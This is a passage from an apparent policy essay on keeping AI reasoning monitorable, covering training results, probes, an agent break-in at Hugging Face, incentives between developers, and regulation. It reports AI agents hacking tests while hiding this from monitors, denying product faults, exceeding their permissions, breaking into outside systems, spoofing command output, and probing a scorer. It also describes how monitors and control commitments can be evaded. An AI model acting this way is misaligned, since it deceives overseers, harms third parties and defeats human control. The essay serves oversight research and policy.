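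The second was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had learned to pass visible coding tests while hiding from a monitor that its programs did not really work. The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that denied product faults to customers. It had read invented documents saying that a monitor would look for plans to do this in its reasoning and that it risked being shut down. It learned to be less open even though nobody had penalised its reasoning or shown it examples of hiding anything.

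| Model | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on coding tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Denies product faults | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

By these figures, the monitor missed a hack in about 85 of 100 coding runs before the training and about 17 afterwards. For the denials, it missed about 34 before and 2 afterwards. Much of the improvement came from better behaviour. The share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the model wrote more of the kind of reasoning that already led it to correct programs.

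Longer reasoning does not explain the result on coding. When the researchers simply rewarded the coding model for writing more, until its reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the hacks. Without the limit on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the hacks but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other runs. The limit reduced the false alarm rate to 3.9%.

### What could still go wrong

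The method does put pressure on the reasoning, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid such pressure unless it improves outputs or actions. This pressure is less likely to teach concealment than a monitor's penalty is, but it rewards informative text whether or not it is honest. If a model always writes "tidy up the tests" before deleting them, the phrase predicts the deletion very well and earns a high reward, but a monitor that reads it literally will miss the deletion. The limit on changed meanings would not help if the model already used the phrase that way.

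Anwar and colleagues write that monitoring can fail because the text lacks the necessary information, because people can't understand it, or because the monitor misreads it. Their reward addresses only the lack of information. They checked whether models had gained points by copying the final answer into the reasoning, and found that removing the copies hardly changed the results.

It is also unclear whether the gains would last through further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. The method had no meaningful effect on how well the compressed model could control its reasoning when instructed to, so a model might write openly by default and still be able to stop doing so. The tests did not include agents that work through long tasks in many steps, where the method would require more computation. It reuses responses that reinforcement learning already produces, but it has to score every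 output against every reasoning text, so 16 responses to one question require 256 scores.

For now, a developer could reasonably try this training on a copy of a model, then compare the copy with the original using tests that weren't part of the training. It is too early to rely on this method to repair reasoning that other training has damaged.

### Limit depth and compression when choosing a design

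Rewards can't get a model to write out much of its reasoning if it no longer needs to. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to consider monitorability in design decisions. All else being equal, the Frontier Model Forum prefers designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much by looking inside the model. It also suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

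However, looping saved 6.8% to 18.0% of training compute in the *SMELT* experiments. If that held for a training run with $500 million of computing, a developer that refused to use loops would give up savings of $34 million to $90 million.

A developer can set a limit on opaque serial depth before training begins, when the design is still easy to change. The limit should cover the number of loops the model runs in use as well as in training. It should also rule out designs that let hidden reasoning continue from one token to the next, since a per-token limit does little to restrict them.

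Even if developers limit a model's depth, it can do more in each forward pass as its pretraining improves. draganover wants all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without writing out their reasoning. Before paying for the next model's full training, a developer could use this data to estimate how much written reasoning the model will need.

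*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to end its forward passes early when the next token is easy to predict. In those cases, a model may have spare computation for hidden reasoning. Stopping after a few layers leaves less room for this, so the model may have to write down more of its reasoning. According to the paper, this should make models easier to monitor, but it would also make their reasoning longer.

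Compression is easier to adjust than depth. Anwar and colleagues compressed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning with a length penalty that applied only when every response to a question was correct, and only to responses longer than the median. If the median was 8,000 tokens and the longest response was 16,000, a response of 12,000 tokens lost half a point. The average reasoning text on the science questions shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while the score for legibility and coverage fell by only about 8%. After the training for mutual information, the average rose back to 35 sentences.

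So a developer may be able to cut a lot of repetition without losing much that a reader needs. But that score measured whether the text explained the answer, and a compressed text could explain the answer and still omit a sign of misconduct. A developer should therefore repeat the monitorability tests at each stage of compression and stop compressing when the results get worse.

Xiong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made reasoning more monitorable when the training tasks were of medium difficulty, but hardly at all when they were very hard. Letting the model write longer texts during training could also reduce the gain, even when its performance improved. Leading developers want to train on hard tasks that require long reasoning, so they can't assume that training will also make the reasoning more monitorable.

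### Prepare a substitute that reads the model's internal state

If written reasoning stops being useful anyway, developers will need another way to tell what a model is about to do. The simplest candidate is a probe, a small classifier trained to make predictions from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it runs.

Anwar and colleagues compared a probe with monitors that read the text. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model harmful questions from three collections, stopped its reasoning partway, and tried to predict whether the answer would be unsafe. The table shows the average of each method's accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe cases, so guessing would score 50%. The text monitor shown is the better of the two they tested.

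| Collection | Text monitor, before | Probe, before | Text monitor, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 73.6% |

"Before" and "after" refer to the training for mutual information. The probe did better than the text monitor every time, but even 80% accuracy is too low for a monitor to be used alone. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe and the probe correctly classifies 80% of safe answers and 80% of unsafe ones, it will raise about 250 false alarms for every unsafe answer it finds.

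Training a probe also requires examples of the behaviour it should detect, and the probe can detect only that behaviour. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to find out what the agents had been planning, and nobody would have trained a probe for that in advance. With a readable transcript, a person can go back and look for answers to questions nobody had thought of when the model wrote it.

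The probe may not be an independent backup either. It became more accurate when the written reasoning became more informative, so it might get worse if the reasoning does.

A translator would be more flexible. In a method from late 2025 called activation oracles, a language model learns to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. These oracles could recover facts that researchers had trained into a model but that were not in its input. But a translator can also produce a fluent guess, and without the written reasoning, a developer would have little to check it against.

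In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum judged that methods for looking inside models could not yet replace chain-of-thought monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI still has no promising backup, though it is investing more in finding one. The lack of a backup matters because OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, the arguments it uses to show that training and using a model are safe enough.

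The best time to develop a substitute for reading the reasoning, such as a probe or translator, is while the reasoning is still readable. A developer can then run it alongside the text monitor and investigate cases where the two disagree. The substitute's results should stay out of the training reward, since a model trained to satisfy a probe might learn to evade it too.

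## Give someone other than the user the duty to ask

Readable reasoning is useful only if someone reads it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 described what they were doing in readable text, but OpenAI examined it only afterwards. Users could not have asked for it, because the agents were taking an internal test and the main model had never been released. In such cases the demand has to come from someone else, such as the developer's safety staff, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a court.

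### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the break-in. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the server that hosted the board, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI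 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

The alerts concerned network traffic and a failing server, so responders could learn little from them about what the agents were trying to do. They could have learned more from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly when its staff used coding agents, not in research tests. It estimates that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was reviewing an attack it already knew about, and the outside investigators did not check the estimate.

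An earlier alarm would also have needed a better response than the one in June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what the agents' reasoning added to the record of their actions. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and they recognised that this was outside their task. The reasoning also helped explain falsified records. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly substituted another command. In its reasoning, the agent noted with excitement that the trick had worked.

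The agents made little effort to falsify the reasoning itself. METR is not sure why, but suggests they may have learned to disregard who reads it, since OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, keeping graders away from the reasoning helped prevent falsification here.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and the three investigators used about $400,000 of free AI usage from OpenAI to analyse them. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. With readable transcripts, the investigators could at least check some passages themselves.

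The investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the agreed questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the safeguards had worked. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. METR took no payment, found OpenAI forthcoming and stands by its findings. But it acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting.

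### Why companies may provide too little readability

A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable bears the burden but gets only part of the benefit. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI monitored its models. OpenAI has put the compute overhead of its new monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A competitor without such monitoring could use that compute to build better models.

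An example with invented numbers shows how competition could lead two developers to abandon readable reasoning. Each earns 10 points if both keep readable designs. Switching to an opaque design saves a developer 3 points, but every switch lowers both developers' earnings by 2 points, because an undetected incident at one would damage trust in both. In the third column of the table, customers do not react. In the last, a developer that switches alone loses another 2 points because some customers move to its rival's readable model. For simplicity, the rival gains nothing from these customers.

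| Developer A | Developer B | Points for A and B if customers don't react | Points for A and B if customers avoid a lone switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Opaque | Readable | 11 and 8 | 9 and 8 |
| Readable | Opaque | 8 and 11 | 8 and 9 |
| Opaque | Opaque | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |

If customers don't react, each developer does better by switching away from readable reasoning, whatever the other does. It gets 11 points instead of 10 if its rival keeps readable reasoning, and 9 instead of 8 if its rival switches. Both therefore switch and get 9 points each, instead of the 10 they would have had if both had kept it. Telling each developer truthfully what the other is doing would not change this, but a fine of more than 1 point for switching would remove the incentive to switch.

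If customers avoid a lone switcher, neither developer wants to go first. But a developer that believes its rival has switched expects 9 points from following and 8 from staying. With these numbers, a developer expects to do better by switching if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to have switched. A false rumour could therefore lead both to switch, even though neither wanted to.

When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki responded to the reports about Astra's architecture, he said he wanted to prevent this kind of race. His assurance about the model's depth could calm competitors only if they believed him, and they had no way to check it. A figure that outsiders had verified would have been more convincing.

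Verification matters for customers too, because they can avoid opaque models only if they know which models are opaque. Without reliable information, developers face the same situation as when customers don't react.

The table covers only developers and customers. If each switch also left outsiders such as Hugging Face 5 points worse off, neither developer's calculation would change. This is the main argument for a legal duty, and it holds even if all the companies mean well.

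### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The ideal is a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" and admits is harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to release. The company's own safety group reviews risks, and a board committee oversees it.

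OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring decline beyond an undefined limit, but it would accept a further decline if it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The company can decide for itself whether such evidence is good enough.

How a company measures such a limit matters as much as the number it chooses. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's misconduct, and the company promises that the detection rate for each new model will be no more than 5 percentage points below the rate for the last. The rate could fall to 85%, 80% and then 75% over three generations without breaking the promise. Measuring the limit from a fixed starting point, with the same tests and the same rate of false alarms, would prevent this.

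By December OpenAI wanted its competitors to accept limits too. The plan in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed levels of capability. Monitorability would be the first check, but the proposal doesn't set a pass mark. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. The table shows the same problem when customers don't react.

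The Frontier Model Forum already offers shared norms, including publishing monitorability tests and preferring designs that need written reasoning. But it says the most important ones apply "all else equal" and that other considerations may override them. For example, it accepts that future research might favour training models on their reasoning steps even if this made them harder to monitor. The norms can therefore guide only companies that already want to keep reasoning readable.

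Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such a code also needs evidence that models obey it, and a record of their reasoning would help show whether a model stopped because of the rules or because it failed to find a way around them.

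### What outside evaluators could check

Companies have given outsiders access before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier review for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But voluntary access can be brief. The UK's AISI had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can oversee the model as an agent.

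In September 2026 Redwood Research proposed a more regular arrangement with three parts:

- **Verified reports on design:** Companies would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their models' designs allow, using opaque serial depth or a similar measure. Outsiders could verify this without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.
- **Outside tests:** Companies would publish their evidence on monitorability. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.
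- **A published policy:** Each company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that they are safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

In one of the suggested experiments, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. Evaluators would first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the instructions, and finally train it to evade the monitor, partly because an untrained model might deliberately hide its ability.

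The proposal covers general-purpose internal models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, so it would probably have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Companies would report about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new design greatly increased a model's hidden depth. They would also disclose roughly how much research computing and how many researchers they devote to such designs, so that outsiders could anticipate a change.

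The table compares these voluntary measures. Its last column describes how a company could follow each measure's wording while letting its models' reasoning become harder to monitor.

| Measure | Who checks | What triggers action | How to evade it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's safety group and a board committee | Continuing a major training run | Rely on tests that the model recognises as tests |
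| OpenAI's limit on lost monitoring | OpenAI | Passing an unpublished limit | Choose the limit after seeing the results |
| Frontier Model Forum's norms | Each company | A choice of training method or design | Decide that all else is not equal |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft | Nothing yet, because the code is a draft | Test whether models know the rules, not whether they follow them |
| Redwood Research's proposal | Outside evaluators | The calendar, or a large increase in hidden depth | Develop the new design in models just below the capability cut-off |

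Redwood Research's proposal is the hardest to evade because the company does not check itself. But it is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires developers to keep reasoning readable, but both could still produce information about how readable that reasoning is.

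The EU places special duties on companies providing the most capable general-purpose models. These companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and those that sign its safety chapter file a safety report on each model with the EU's AI Office. Constantin argues that this gives a named recipient to the monitorability reports that Korbak and colleagues asked developers to produce in 2025. But the code mentions transparency into chains of thought only as an example of an emerging safety measure, so a company can use other measures instead.

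Article 55 of the Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never did this with the research model that drove most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, also took part, so the duty may have applied to its share of the attack.

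California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian and European rules, also covers some internal models that pose a risk of circumventing oversight.

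California's attorney general can seek penalties against a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes published promises more valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. For example, a promise only to "consider" monitorability is much harder to break than a commitment to a minimum monitorability score.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would also have to report certain events, including a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents in the Hugging Face hack were taking a structured test when they escaped, so a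 developer could argue that it would not have to report such an escape.

Three broader proposals were before Congress in early December, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator could test for monitorability as part of its evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, who could examine models before release.

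| Law or bill | Who checks | What triggers action | How to evade it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office | Placing a model on the market, or a serious incident | Use the model only internally, or rely on other safety measures |
| California's frontier AI law | State authorities, including the attorney general | Training above the compute threshold, or breaking a published framework | Stay below the threshold, or promise little about reasoning |
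| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed event outside testing | Classify the activity as a test |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment and to support independent assessments. Testing before deployment would miss a model that a company never deploys, so a legal duty to report on monitorability should start when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, even if only staff or automated tests use it.

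### Who is accountable when an agent does harm

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that AI must not be made more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

Legal responsibility often depends on why someone acted. According to Just Security, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent. Courts infer state of mind from what the person said and did. An AI agent's reasoning also matters as evidence, even if nobody treats the agent as a criminal. Suppose the payments agent from the school notebooks example pays the supplier 66 euros when the limit is 60. The payment log looks the same whether the agent misread the instruction or understood it and ignored it to get the job done. The reasoning may show which happened, and that would affect how the developer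 should repair the agent and whether the developer should have foreseen the problem.

But liability could make companies less willing to keep readable reasoning, because a clear record can show that a company had evidence of danger and did nothing. A company with an opaque model can say it could not have known. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by letting courts draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer chose a design that leaves no usable record. Courts can already do something similar when a party destroys evidence.

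Even a clear chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an action, so a court should check it against what the agent did, as it would a witness's account. Courts act only after harm has occurred and someone has sued or brought charges. They can give companies a reason to keep records, but they can't read the agent's reasoning day to day.

### Objections to a duty

Some people doubt that written reasoning is reliable enough to build rules on. Henry recounts that the physicist Barak Shoshany called containment and monitoring "disproven", citing the Hugging Face incident, and replies that the monitoring had not been running. His reply answers the point about the incident but doesn't address the evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than twenty ways in which current oversight could degrade, and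 the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant. A rule that required only readable text could soon reward developers for producing clear reasoning that leaves out what is important.

This is a good argument against treating readable text as proof of safety, but not against a duty to measure and report. AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because companies don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Regular reports would make the loss visible. The duty should therefore cover what monitors can detect and allow evidence from several methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that combines probes of a model's internal activity with AI reviewers, automated investigations and human responders.

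Companies can also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets and let rivals copy their models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked and what agents did. If these records included raw reasoning, competitors could train on it. Companies would also have a reason to make the reasoning look good, which is the Frontier Model Forum's concern about publishing it.

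Auditors can be given access to reasoning that isn't made public. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that external auditors need access to hidden reasoning to evaluate a model after its release. OpenAI showed that this is possible when it gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but limited what METR could quote. A legal right of access could work the same way, except that a regulator or an independent body would settle disputes about redactions. Auditors would then have less reason to worry that they might not be invited back after a critical report.

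Finally, a fixed taboo could block safe designs. A ban on running layers more than once, for example, would rule out some looped models but allow ordinary models of the same depth. It could also prevent developers from using latent reasoning after researchers had learned to read it. The Forum's preference for written reasoning avoids this because it would lapse once researchers could read latent reasoning.

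Redwood Research proposes using depth to decide which designs need closer testing, and having each company state what results would clear a design. The clearance should apply only to the number of loops that the evaluators tested. Tests can still miss a weakness, and a company can find it hard to give up a design once its products depend on it. Redwood Research therefore wants the tests to cover research prototypes, since a company can abandon an unsuitable design more easily early in development.
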